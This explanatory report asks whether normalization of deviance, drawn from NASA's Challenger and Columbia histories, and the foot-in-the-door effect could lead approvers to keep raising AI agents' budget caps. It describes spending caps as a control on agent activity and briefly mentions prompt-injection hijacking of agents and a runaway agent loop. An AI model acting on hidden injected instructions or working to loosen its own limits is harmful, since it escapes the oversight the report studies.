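# Normalization of deviance and the gradual approval of larger budgets for AI agents

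## What happens when an AI agent asks for a larger budget?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, software or money to pursue a task over many steps. An organization that runs agents can set a resource limit, or cap, on the money, computing power, running time or helper agents they may use in a period. Sometimes an agent reaches its cap before finishing its work. A request to raise the cap is an increase request, and the person or body that grants or refuses it is the approver.

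One such decision seldom matters much, but a long run of them might. Two ideas from outside computing suggest that if approvers grant each slightly larger request because the last one did no harm, the limit can climb to a dangerous level without any single decision looking risky. Normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on NASA, describes how a group comes to accept departures from its own standard after they repeatedly happen without disaster. The foot-in-the-door effect is the finding in social psychology that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. Both ideas are older than AI agents and apply here only by analogy, since no published experiment seems to have followed an approver through a long series of budget requests from an agent.

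### What an agent spends

An AI agent runs the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, then the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lets developers cap this loop by the number of tool-using turns or by dollars. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time if the instruction is as open-ended as "improve this codebase". *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a command that keeps OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, looping until it judges its goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers meter their models.

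Most of what an agent uses costs money, so a dollar cap limits several things at once. Under Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the running total for a session (one continuous job) includes model tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at $0.08 an hour. If the agent starts helper agents, they share its budget and have no caps of their own.

### Alerts and hard limits

Some spending limits only alert someone when spending reaches a set figure, while others stop further use. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that, for companies that build on its models, requests continue after a spend alert, but once spending reaches a hard limit they fail until someone raises or removes the limit or a new month begins. The wording of the settings can mislead, because a "monthly spend limit" may only monitor spending until someone also switches on "Enforce a hard limit", according to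 OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. For a time, there was no option to enforce a hard limit. Users in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that the "monthly budget" was only a soft threshold and that they had no way to make spending stop.

Spending can also slightly exceed a hard limit. OpenAI warns that enforcement takes a moment to spread through its systems. Anthropic checks a session's total between model requests and lets the request under way finish. A stricter design sets the money aside before each request. In OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), a program calculates the most that the next request could cost and refuses to send it if the balance would not cover that amount. The example, with made-up prices, is a customer-support ticket with a budget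 of two cents. The first reply costs one cent and a second could cost up to 1.46 cents, so the program stops after the first.

Usually the same people control the alert and the hard limit. At OpenAI, organization owners can set spend limits for the organization and its projects, and project owners can set them for their own project. The same settings include alerts. Ordinary project members can spend money but can't change the limit. In Anthropic's developer console, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a Workspace Admin has full control of a workspace's settings, while the billing role can only view them. Those settings include the monthly limit and the email notification. Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* states that a workspace's limit must be lower than the organization's. For the company-wide plans in Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based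 Enterprise plans*, owners set the limits, and on the Enterprise version people whose role includes managing billing can also review requests for more.

Both companies expect customers to raise their caps. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* says that alerts at 75 and 90 percent of an organization's limit are meant to give administrators "time to raise the cap before anyone gets blocked mid-task". OpenAI mentions raising the limit as one response to an alert, along with adjusting usage and investigating unexpected traffic.

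### One request, step by step

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) documents a complete run with real costs. The agent was told to write a brief on the market for observability software (tools that monitor other software) and to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at ten cents. After 11 tool calls and about 14 seconds of activity, the agent had spent 12 cents and paused before writing any of the brief. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00. The agent resumed where it had stopped, without further instruction, and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

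Here the developer was also the approver and didn't have to justify a larger budget to anyone. In an organization, someone has to state a need. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent nearing the end of its budget should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more resources, instead of failing abruptly. In current products, the surrounding software or the agent's user usually makes the request. GitHub's command-line coding agent stops at the limit and prompts the user, who can raise the limit and continue the session. According to GitHub's *Configure a session limit*, the message that triggers this prompt contains the maximum and the amount used, with no field for a reason.

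When an employee asks on the agent's behalf, the approver has more information. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the approver sees the employee's usage, current limit and written justification, along with a recommended new limit that the approver can edit, then presses "Approve" or "Deny". Members of Bowdoin, an American college, apply through its *Change Claude Funding or Usage Limits* page with a short reason, "such as increased project needs", and staff typically make a straightforward change within two to three business days.

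The approver sees little history. In Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, a pending request normally includes the member's current limit and spending so far that month, which Anthropic considers enough to decide on. The request doesn't specify an amount, so the approver chooses the new limit. It also doesn't list earlier raises, so an administrator who wants to see a member's previously approved requests has to run a separate search.

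When a request is approved, the new cap overwrites the old one. Anthropic's instructions for temporarily raising a cap in an emergency therefore begin with recording the current cap, so that someone can restore it afterwards. Anyone who wants to know how far a cap has risen also needs a baseline, meaning the cap set at the last full review, but neither company lists one among the things an approver sees.

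The work then resumes, and in Anthropic's sessions this happens automatically. The approver need not be human. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could decide whether to raise a session's cap. Anthropic gives administrators an example policy in which a script approves requests from members whose current cap is below some threshold and sends the rest to a person.

### What a cap bounds besides money

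The obvious reason to cap an agent's budget is to limit spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, drawn from public reports on 21 software frameworks for building agents. In a typical pattern, an agent retries a failing step at a few cents a time until the total reaches thousands of dollars. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the catalog shows that they recur across independent projects but not how common they are. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives a secondhand account of a more expensive case, in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification and the team found out eleven days later from a $47,000 invoice.

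The eleven days are at least as worrying as the money, because the system spent them doing something its owners did not want and nobody knew. These agents were only talking to each other, but agents able to send email, change code or buy things could have been doing that instead. An agent needs a model request to choose each new step, so a hard limit on requests also limits how much it can do before a person has to step in. The limit works even when nobody has diagnosed the fault, whether the agent is stuck, has misread its instructions or has been hijacked by an outsider. An alert gives this protection only if somebody reads it and acts.

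Besides extending the run, a larger budget can increase how much an agent does at once, which leaves less time to notice a mistake. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for agents, points out that an agent with more compute can run larger swarms of copies, with more reasoning steps and more memory.

Still, a spending cap is a crude safety device. Deleting a database can cost a fraction of a cent. The cap bounds the volume of activity and leaves the harm of any one action to other controls, such as permissions. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) handles this by treating an agent's autonomy as a privilege with three budgets: money, risk (including how far damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it) and human attention. Its rule is to choose the plan with the highest value of

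E(V) − λC − μE(L) − νH

subject to mandatory security rules. V is the value of the usable work, C the cost, L the loss if something fails and H the human attention required; E marks an expected value, and the organization chooses the weights λ, μ and ν. Set beside this formula, the information in a typical increase request looks thin. The approver sees C clearly and may get a sentence about V. The request has no standard place for L or H, although a larger budget can raise both.

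### The worked case

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a company runs a team of software agents that fix bugs and write tests. After a full review, the company gives the team a hard limit of $1,000 a week, which is the baseline. Every week the team spends its full cap and asks to raise it by 10 percent, so the first request is for an extra $100. The approver sees the current cap, the week's spending and a one-line reason, and approves the request. Each week passes without visible harm such as an outage, a complaint or a surprising bill. After a while the team has a clean record, meaning a run of past approvals after which nobody saw any harm.

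Real requests would be less regular than this, but the weekly period is realistic. GitHub introduced weekly token limits for individual users of its Copilot assistant because long agent runs, many of them in parallel, were becoming too expensive.

The example so far doesn't show that the approver is making a mistake. A cap that is too low also wastes money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that people underestimate how agents' costs accumulate, and describes a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget. But it also calls plain usage limits naïve, because an agent that hits one leaves behind unfinished work that somebody has already paid for. Avilla's ten-cent session produced no brief. If the company's agents are clearing more bugs each week, and the fixes are worth more than they cost, a sensible manager would want the budget to rise.

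The worrying alternative is a ratchet, in which a limit rises easily and seldom comes down. On a chart of weekly spending, it can look identical to ordinary growth in useful work, but the reason for each raise can help distinguish them. In a ratchet, people approve this week's raise because last week's went fine, whereas with ordinary growth someone can point to the additional work and check it. OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026) offers administrators breakdowns by user, product and model to separate growth that comes from valuable work from usage that needs a closer look.

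A budget increase can also outlast the need for it. OpenAI's approvers can make an increase temporary, so that it expires at the end of the usage period, or permanent, so that it stands until an administrator or owner changes it. Defaults and habits matter because an approval has a more lasting effect than a refusal. Under Anthropic's process, a member whose request an administrator has denied can send a new one right away, while an approved limit carries over from month to month until someone lowers it. If administrators kept approving permanent increases and never reduced any, limits would only rise, even if each approval had seemed reasonable at the time.

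The worked case assumes the ratchet, in which the approver says yes each week because of the clean record and nobody goes back to the original review. The agents may well be doing useful work throughout, which would justify the spending. But the company would still not know how much damage they could do in a bad week at the new cap, because it last assessed this when the cap was $1,000.

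## What did Diane Vaughan find at NASA, and does it fit budget approvals?

In the worked case, each approval relies on the one before. NASA made a similar series of decisions about the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The series ended on January 28, 1986, when a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she arrived at the idea of normalization of deviance by reviewing those decisions one at a time.

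### Five years of approvals

Crews assembled each booster from steel segments. At every joint, a primary and a backup rubber O-ring kept the hot gas inside, with putty packed in front of them as a heat shield. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't expect hot gas to touch the rings at all. The original standard therefore allowed no erosion of the rings.

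Doubts about the joint predated the first flight. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted they would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected, and in a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the gap would cause significant problems. NASA used larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

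In November 1981, the second shuttle flight returned with a primary ring eroded 0.053 inches deep. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a joint between segments, but no one reported it to the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, which meant a leak past the primary ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required systems like this one to survive a single failure, but in March 1983 a headquarters official signed a waiver and the flights continued.

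A flight in February 1984 damaged rings in both boosters, and this time the engineers set a limit. They calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. On March 30, headquarters approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur. The standard had moved from zero to 0.090 inches, about 5 percent less than the laboratory ring had withstood.

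Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before launch, technicians blew air into each joint to test the rings, and over time they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not hide a bad ring. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then shot through them. At the joints with the rocket nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase, and to 88 percent after the second. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission they had known the holes could contribute to erosion.

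The January 24, 1985 launch was the coldest yet, with the seals at 53°F. Hot gas got past primary seals and left black soot behind them, and for the first time a backup seal showed signs of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the next flight might have the same problem, but concluded that the condition was "acceptable", though "not desirable". The briefing was 18 pages at Marshall, but by the time it reached headquarters it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

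In June 1985, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found 0.171 inches of erosion on the primary ring, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The primary ring had never sealed, and the backup had held despite 0.032 inches of erosion. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems that staff must resolve or explain before a flight. He waived it for each of the next six flights. He reasoned that the old leak check had missed a defective ring and that a check at higher pressure would catch the next one. A member of the Commission later suggested to him that when erosion exceeded the predicted maximum, NASA had simply decided that it could tolerate that too, and Mulloy agreed.

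Thiokol was also testing how quickly a squeezed ring springs back to follow moving metal. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In August, officials at headquarters heard a full history of the erosion and a recommendation that it was safe to keep flying. In December, a Thiokol manager asked for the erosion problem to be marked as closed, although nobody had fixed it, and he told the Commission's chairman that he did so because he had been asked to.

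On January 27, 1986, NASA and Thiokol held a teleconference because very cold weather was forecast for the launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature for which they had flight data. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. The Commission found one when it included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

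### Why nobody stopped

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The commission also held individual managers responsible. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the commissioners believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

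Vaughan at first agreed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. She was collecting cases of misconduct by organizations, and NASA seemed like a good one. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. The commissioners had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan writes that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and had allowed an exception. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because a NASA procedure from 1981 required engineers to judge, before each launch, whether the risks they couldn't remove were acceptable.

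At least one fact in the official record counts against Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that managers at that level apparently did not know about this one. Still, most of the decisions in the history above received the proper reviews and signatures. Vaughan wanted to understand how people who were following the procedures ended up approving something so dangerous.

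Part of her answer is the production of culture, her term for how a working group builds its own shared idea of what is acceptable. She found the same sequence at launch after launch, and she calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Engineers discovered damage and treated it as a possible sign of danger, then analyzed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent. For example, the 0.090-inch limit gave later reviewers a number to compare new damage with, and damage within the limit no longer needed a new argument.

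Vaughan argues that the sequence kept repeating because of the culture of production. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget from the start, and NASA had promised frequent flights in return for funding. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, so these pressures felt normal to them. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". In ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), she says that a belief in acceptable risk formed within the group and the wider culture of production pushed it forward.

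To catch mistakes, NASA had several safety bodies and a four-level review before every flight, and everyone in the review knew about the erosion. Vaughan blames what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization is divided up can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Day-long arguments over thick packets of charts at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Outside safety inspectors came rarely and depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious. The signs of trouble were also hard to read, because several clean flights might follow a damaged one, and once damage became common it seemed routine.

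Vaughan's strongest evidence that the managers weren't reckless is that the engineers had agreed with them. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments that supported earlier launches. They weren't powerless, since they had once gotten a launch delayed by two months. She concludes that firing the managers would not have prevented another accident, because their replacements would have faced the same pressures.

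### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compared the history of the foam with that of the O-rings and applied Vaughan's term to both. Foam may have come off on every mission. The piece to the left of the strut that attached the shuttle to its tank had come off on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) recount in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that NASA had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item" a few months before the accident.

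The board's use of the term is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because Vaughan testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. But the facts about the foam don't depend on her. She had also written in 1996 that NASA's budget pressures were returning and that its system would produce another accident. She was right about the accident, although she didn't predict when or how it would happen.

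### The budget approver in NASA's place

Most of the elements of this history have a counterpart in the worked case.

| Element | NASA and the seals | The company and its agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original standard | No hot gas reaches the rings | $1,000 a week, set after a full review |
| Departure from it | Erosion, then gas past the primary ring | A cap higher than anyone has reviewed |
| Production of culture | A safe landing turns the last decision into a precedent | A quiet week turns the last cap into the starting point for the next |
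| Culture of production | Launch schedules and a tight budget | Bugs waiting for a fix, and agents that stop halfway when the money runs out |
| Structural secrecy | Eighteen pages shrink to one chart | The request shows the current cap and spending, without the earlier raises |
| Formal barrier | A launch constraint, waived for six flights in a row | A hard limit, raised whenever it stops the agents |

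The parachute manager's remark also applies to agent budgets. The cost of running agents appears on every request, but the damage that a larger team of agents could do has no obvious economic consequence until it happens, so an approver can easily attend to the bill and neglect the risk.

The comparison is weakest on warning signs. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea, took them apart and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch. A higher budget may leave nothing to measure. If the agents spend $1,500 instead of $1,000 and nothing goes wrong, there is no eroded ring on anyone's desk. The closest parallel at NASA is the fourth shuttle flight, in 1982, whose boosters sank. The shuttle landed safely and nobody ever learned what had happened to its seals. A week in which the agents cause no complaint and nobody reads their logs is much the same. (How much a string of such weeks can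 prove is a statistical question, and the answer depends on whether the risk stays the same as the cap grows.)

This makes the approver's situation easier to slip into and harder to condemn. From 1984 on, NASA's engineers repeatedly had to explain charred rubber, while the approver has no such evidence to explain away. But that evidence is also why people can say NASA was wrong. Without something similar, an outsider who sees a budget cap rising can't tell whether the company is drifting towards an accident or has found a good use for its agents.

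The word "deviance" poses a different problem, because an authorized raise breaks no rule. By Vaughan's account, NASA's flights didn't either, so this alone doesn't rule out the comparison. Outsiders, and later the participants themselves, saw the flights as deviant because NASA had moved so far from what it once considered safe. The term therefore applies strictly to a budget only if the original cap reflected a judgment about safety. If the finance department had picked $1,000 because that was what remained in the quarter's budget, a raise to $1,500 would change a spending plan, not depart from a safety standard. The worked case qualifies because the company assessed possible damage at the original cap. Many real caps probably don't qualify, given that the companies selling agents present them mainly as a way to control costs. Trading limits at banks are a closer match because banks set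 them to contain risk.

In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers also decided more carefully than the approver in the worked case. They had calculations and laboratory tests, which safe landings then seemed to confirm but which turned out to be inadequate. The approver has only a one-line reason and a clean record, which is closer to Feynman's Russian roulette than to anything Vaughan describes. One busy person's habit of saying yes may be enough to explain it, without a theory of organizational culture.

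Budget approvals also come faster than shuttle launches did. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions over nearly five years before the Challenger disaster. Someone who approves a budget increase every week makes 24 such decisions in under six months, most likely without an engineer arguing against them.

### Hindsight, and the choice of disasters

Knowing how an accident ended makes earlier decisions look worse, and Vaughan argues that this affected the Commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commissioners called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. They looked at risk charts for the boosters but not for other parts, so they missed that "acceptable risk" was standard wording. They also had only three months to finish.

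But Vaughan also knew the outcome. To limit hindsight, she reconstructed the decisions in the order they were made, using what people knew at the time. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She then sent the draft to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractor. They corrected minor facts, and all but one accepted her interpretation. Their acceptance is some evidence for her account, though it was much kinder to most of them than the official one.

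The exception was Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch. "You make us sound like puppets," he told Vaughan. The documents partly support him. Vaughan reads his 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" as routine language, because that was NASA's official category for the failure of more than 700 shuttle parts. Yet in the same memo, which the Commission reproduces, he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight unless Thiokol put a team on the problem at once. That wording is hard to read as routine. His case suggests that the pressures Vaughan describes were strong but not irresistible, and that a person inside such a process can see where it is leading.

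The choice of cases is a more serious problem. If researchers study only disasters, they will find that people accepted known flaws before every one, but they can't tell how often people accept known flaws and nothing happens. NASA's records suggest that this is common. It accepted residual risks all over the shuttle, and nearly all of the 700 parts in the most serious category never destroyed a shuttle. Vaughan has since studied air traffic control, which mostly avoids accidents, and Vaughan (2024) lists her 2021 book on it, *Dead Reckoning*, as her "negative case". Comparing it with NASA can suggest what helps an organization avoid accidents, but two such different organizations can't show how often accepting known flaws leads to disaster.

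The review by Sedlar and colleagues is the broadest survey of the evidence. They searched four databases for papers on normalization of deviance or of risk, found 147 and kept 33, from fields such as healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. The recurring themes were much like Vaughan's: people grow used to a risk, production pressure encourages shortcuts, and the lack of bad consequences makes the shortcuts feel safe. However, the search selected papers that already used the concept, so it was bound to find it in every industry. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, many of the others were case studies, and the reviewers did not grade the papers' quality. They describe their framework as preliminary.

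They also left out finance, on the grounds that people's motives and the consequences probably differ where there is no physical danger. This makes their findings harder to apply to budgets, but two of their observations are still relevant. The first comes from Dillon and colleagues, who counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each mission and found that the numbers fell in the lead-up to both shuttle accidents. Dillon and colleagues think people had stopped seeing the problems as anomalies, though a falling count could in principle also mean that NASA was fixing things. The second is that a new protective measure can make people feel safe enough to take more shortcuts. A hard limit might reassure an approver that the agents can't do much harm, even as the approver raises it every week.

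### Two applications to AI

In a December 2025 essay, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the trust that companies place in the output of language models. Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text they read (prompt injection), but companies let them take consequential actions anyway. This usually goes well, so people become less careful or stop checking altogether because "it worked last time". In his words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

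This is close to the approver's mistake in the worked case, and attackers make it worse. The O-rings' response to heat and cold didn't depend on anyone's interest in them, but an attacker may ignore an agent with a small budget and become interested once it has a large one. A period without incidents at the lower cap would therefore be a poor guide to the risk at the higher one.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for each in the companies that build AI models. Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. False assurance from prior success appears when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, and developers then hold a more capable successor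 to a lower standard. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in separate teams with different incentives. The last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, draws mostly on Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to supervise. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that write, test and enforce their own safety policies.

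They acknowledge that the full evidence for normalization exists only after a failure and that "consistency is not proof," since the same changes in a company's safety policy could mean that its standards are slipping or that it is learning. They are less careful with the review of 33 studies, which they cite as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined. They also note that AI developers talk about such risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough.

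Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a company's policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest slipping standards. They haven't run this test, and neither they nor Rehberger measured how any approver behaves, so both works remain arguments by analogy. But a company could try a version of the test on its own budget records, by checking whether raises tend to follow new evidence about how the agents behave or just the agents running out of money.

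Willison summarizes Vaughan's idea as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. What she found was different, and the difference matters in practice for budgets. If the danger lay in broken rules, an auditor could find it by checking that the right person had approved each raise, but every raise in the worked case would pass that check.

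## Does granting a small request make people grant a larger one?

An approver could also come to approve larger budgets without the influence of an organization's culture, because each yes makes the next one easier. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea since 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published *Compliance Without Pressure*, the paper that introduced the foot-in-the-door effect. Their experiments tested how individuals responded to two successive requests.

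### The soap survey and the yard sign

For their first experiment, Freedman and Fraser picked 156 women at random from the telephone directory of Palo Alto, California, and divided them into four groups. A caller from a "California Consumers' Group" asked women in two of the groups to answer some questions about household soaps. He questioned those who agreed in one group, but told those who agreed in the other that he was only lining up respondents and would call again if he needed them. He told a third group about the organization and its survey but made no request. Three days later he asked all these women, and a control group he had never called before, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

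In the second, better-known experiment, researchers went from house to house and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition. The cause was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know what each household had heard before, asked to put a safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign was badly lettered and so big that it would hide most of the house. The final analysis covered 112 people.

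| Large request | What came first | Agreed to the large request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men in the home for two hours | Answered the soap questions, if willing | 52.8% |
| | Asked only to agree to answer them | 33.3% |
| | Heard about the survey, no request | 27.8% |
| | No earlier contact | 22.2% |
| Large safe-driving sign in the yard | Small safe-driving sign | 76.0% |
| | Safe-driving petition | 47.8% |
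| | Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 47.6% |
| | "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 47.4% |
| | No earlier contact | 16.7% |

Freedman and Fraser reported only that agreement to the small requests did not differ much between the groups. Popular accounts often say that nearly everyone accepted the small sign, but Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology teacher's close rereading of the paper, found no such figure in it. The paper's percentages also include everyone approached, even people who had refused the small request, so 76 percent isn't the share of people with the small sign who accepted the large one. It is also the highest of four results, and the other three are close to 47 percent.

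Counting everyone, including the women who refused the soap survey, was the right choice because those who agreed to it were probably more obliging to begin with. About two thirds of the women agreed to answer questions, and none of those who refused later let the men in, so roughly 79 percent of those who answered must have agreed to the home visit. Comparing that figure with the control group's 22 percent would probably overstate the effect of the first request. A company could make the same mistake with its own approval records. If people who granted the last budget increase usually grant the next one, that may only mean that some approvers are lenient, or that some teams keep having good reasons to ask.

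Two details of the results bear on budget approvals. Doing the small favor seemed to matter more than promising it. Women who only agreed to answer questions were not much more willing than the control group to grant the larger request (about four more did). In the yard-sign experiment, the effect held even when a different person made the second request, for a different task and cause. People who had signed a petition about the beauty of California were more willing to accept an ugly sign about driving from someone they had never met. If approvers behave the same way, granting one agent a small budget increase could make them more generous to another.

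### The size of the effect

Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, tells students that the technique "often doubles or even triples" the share of people who agree. The original experiments fit that description, but later research mostly does not. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments available by then and found a correlation of r = .17, even under the best conditions, between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts into a difference in agreement rates by

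difference = 2r√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the average agreement rate across the two groups. If half of all the people agree, r = .17 means a gap of 17 percentage points, or about 58 percent against 42. If only 22 percent would agree without a prior request, as in the soap survey, the small request raises the figure to about 38 percent. Freedman and Fraser's best groups correspond to about .32 in the soap survey and .6 in the yard-sign experiment.

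Other reviews agree that the effect exists. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) cites Beaman and colleagues (1983), Fern and colleagues (1986) and Burger (1999) as finding it reliably, although Beaman's group also reported that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or a reversed one. The 2024 paper's own analysis pooled 37 results from experiments with requests for help. In one, people who had agreed to promote a blood drive became more likely to sign up to give blood. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. By the usual conversion, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.2. The soap survey's 22 percent rate of agreement would rise to about 39 percent, or between 33 and 45 percent across the interval. This is close to what Dillard and colleagues found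 forty years earlier.

The true figure could be lower. Half of these 37 results came from samples of 74 people or fewer, and none of the unpublished studies that Ferguson and colleagues obtained were foot-in-the-door experiments, so failed experiments of this kind may remain unpublished. One of two statistical checks suggested that some results were missing, though correcting for them slightly raised the estimate. The effect also varies widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Ferguson and colleagues estimate, about one in ten would be zero or negative.

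Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, directly replicated the soap survey in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013, with less success. In 2003 the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. They add that nobody has matched the size of the effect in the original studies. But people had also become less willing to agree overall by 2013, and few people today would let a group of male strangers search their home because of a phone call. When hardly anyone will agree to a request, a failed replication is weak evidence about requests that people might plausibly grant. Ferguson and colleagues found no sign that the effect had shrunk over the decades in the experiments they pooled.

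### Why it might happen, and when it fails

The most popular explanation is self-perception, the theory that people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do. A woman who has helped with a survey concludes that she is a helpful person and acts accordingly when the next request comes. Freedman and Fraser similarly suggested that people may come to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such requests, which would explain why the cause hardly mattered.

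If that explanation is right, the effect should be stronger when the first favor takes real effort and when the two requests concern the same kind of thing. Ferguson and colleagues tested both predictions on a wider set of 217 results, which included experiments on whether a good deed leads people to behave better or worse afterwards. Neither prediction held once they allowed for other differences between the studies, which leaves the favored explanation with weaker support than the effect itself, even though their test was crude. It counted any real action as effortful, even signing a petition, and anything imagined as effortless.

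A related explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who said yes on Monday would find it awkward to say no on Thursday, whatever they think of themselves. The small request may also change a person's idea of what is normal, so that similar requests begin to look like ones people ordinarily grant. These explanations are hard to separate in an experiment that records only whether someone agreed, but they have different implications for budgets. An approver who acts out of self-image might be helped by a reminder that refusing is part of the job, while one who worries about consistency might need a way to refuse without admitting that the last approval was a mistake.

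Dillard and colleagues found that the effect was weaker when the first request came with an incentive. Self-perception theory would predict this, because people who took money for a favor can attribute their behavior to the money. The length of the delay between requests made no difference in their data, but timing can matter when the same person makes both requests. In a 1999 experiment by Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, people were less willing than a control group to grant the larger request when the same person made it immediately after the small one. They probably felt they had done their share and resented being pushed. A different requester, or a pause of a couple of days, restored the usual effect.

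The evidence is mixed on whether the request has to be for a good cause. Dillard and colleagues concluded in 1984 that it does. In a later experiment, described in *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques*, Dillard and Hale found that whether a request was for a good cause affected how often people agreed to it, but had no demonstrable impact on how the technique worked. If the 1984 conclusion is right, the effect might not apply to a budget for fixing software bugs, which is not a charitable cause.

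### From householders to approvers

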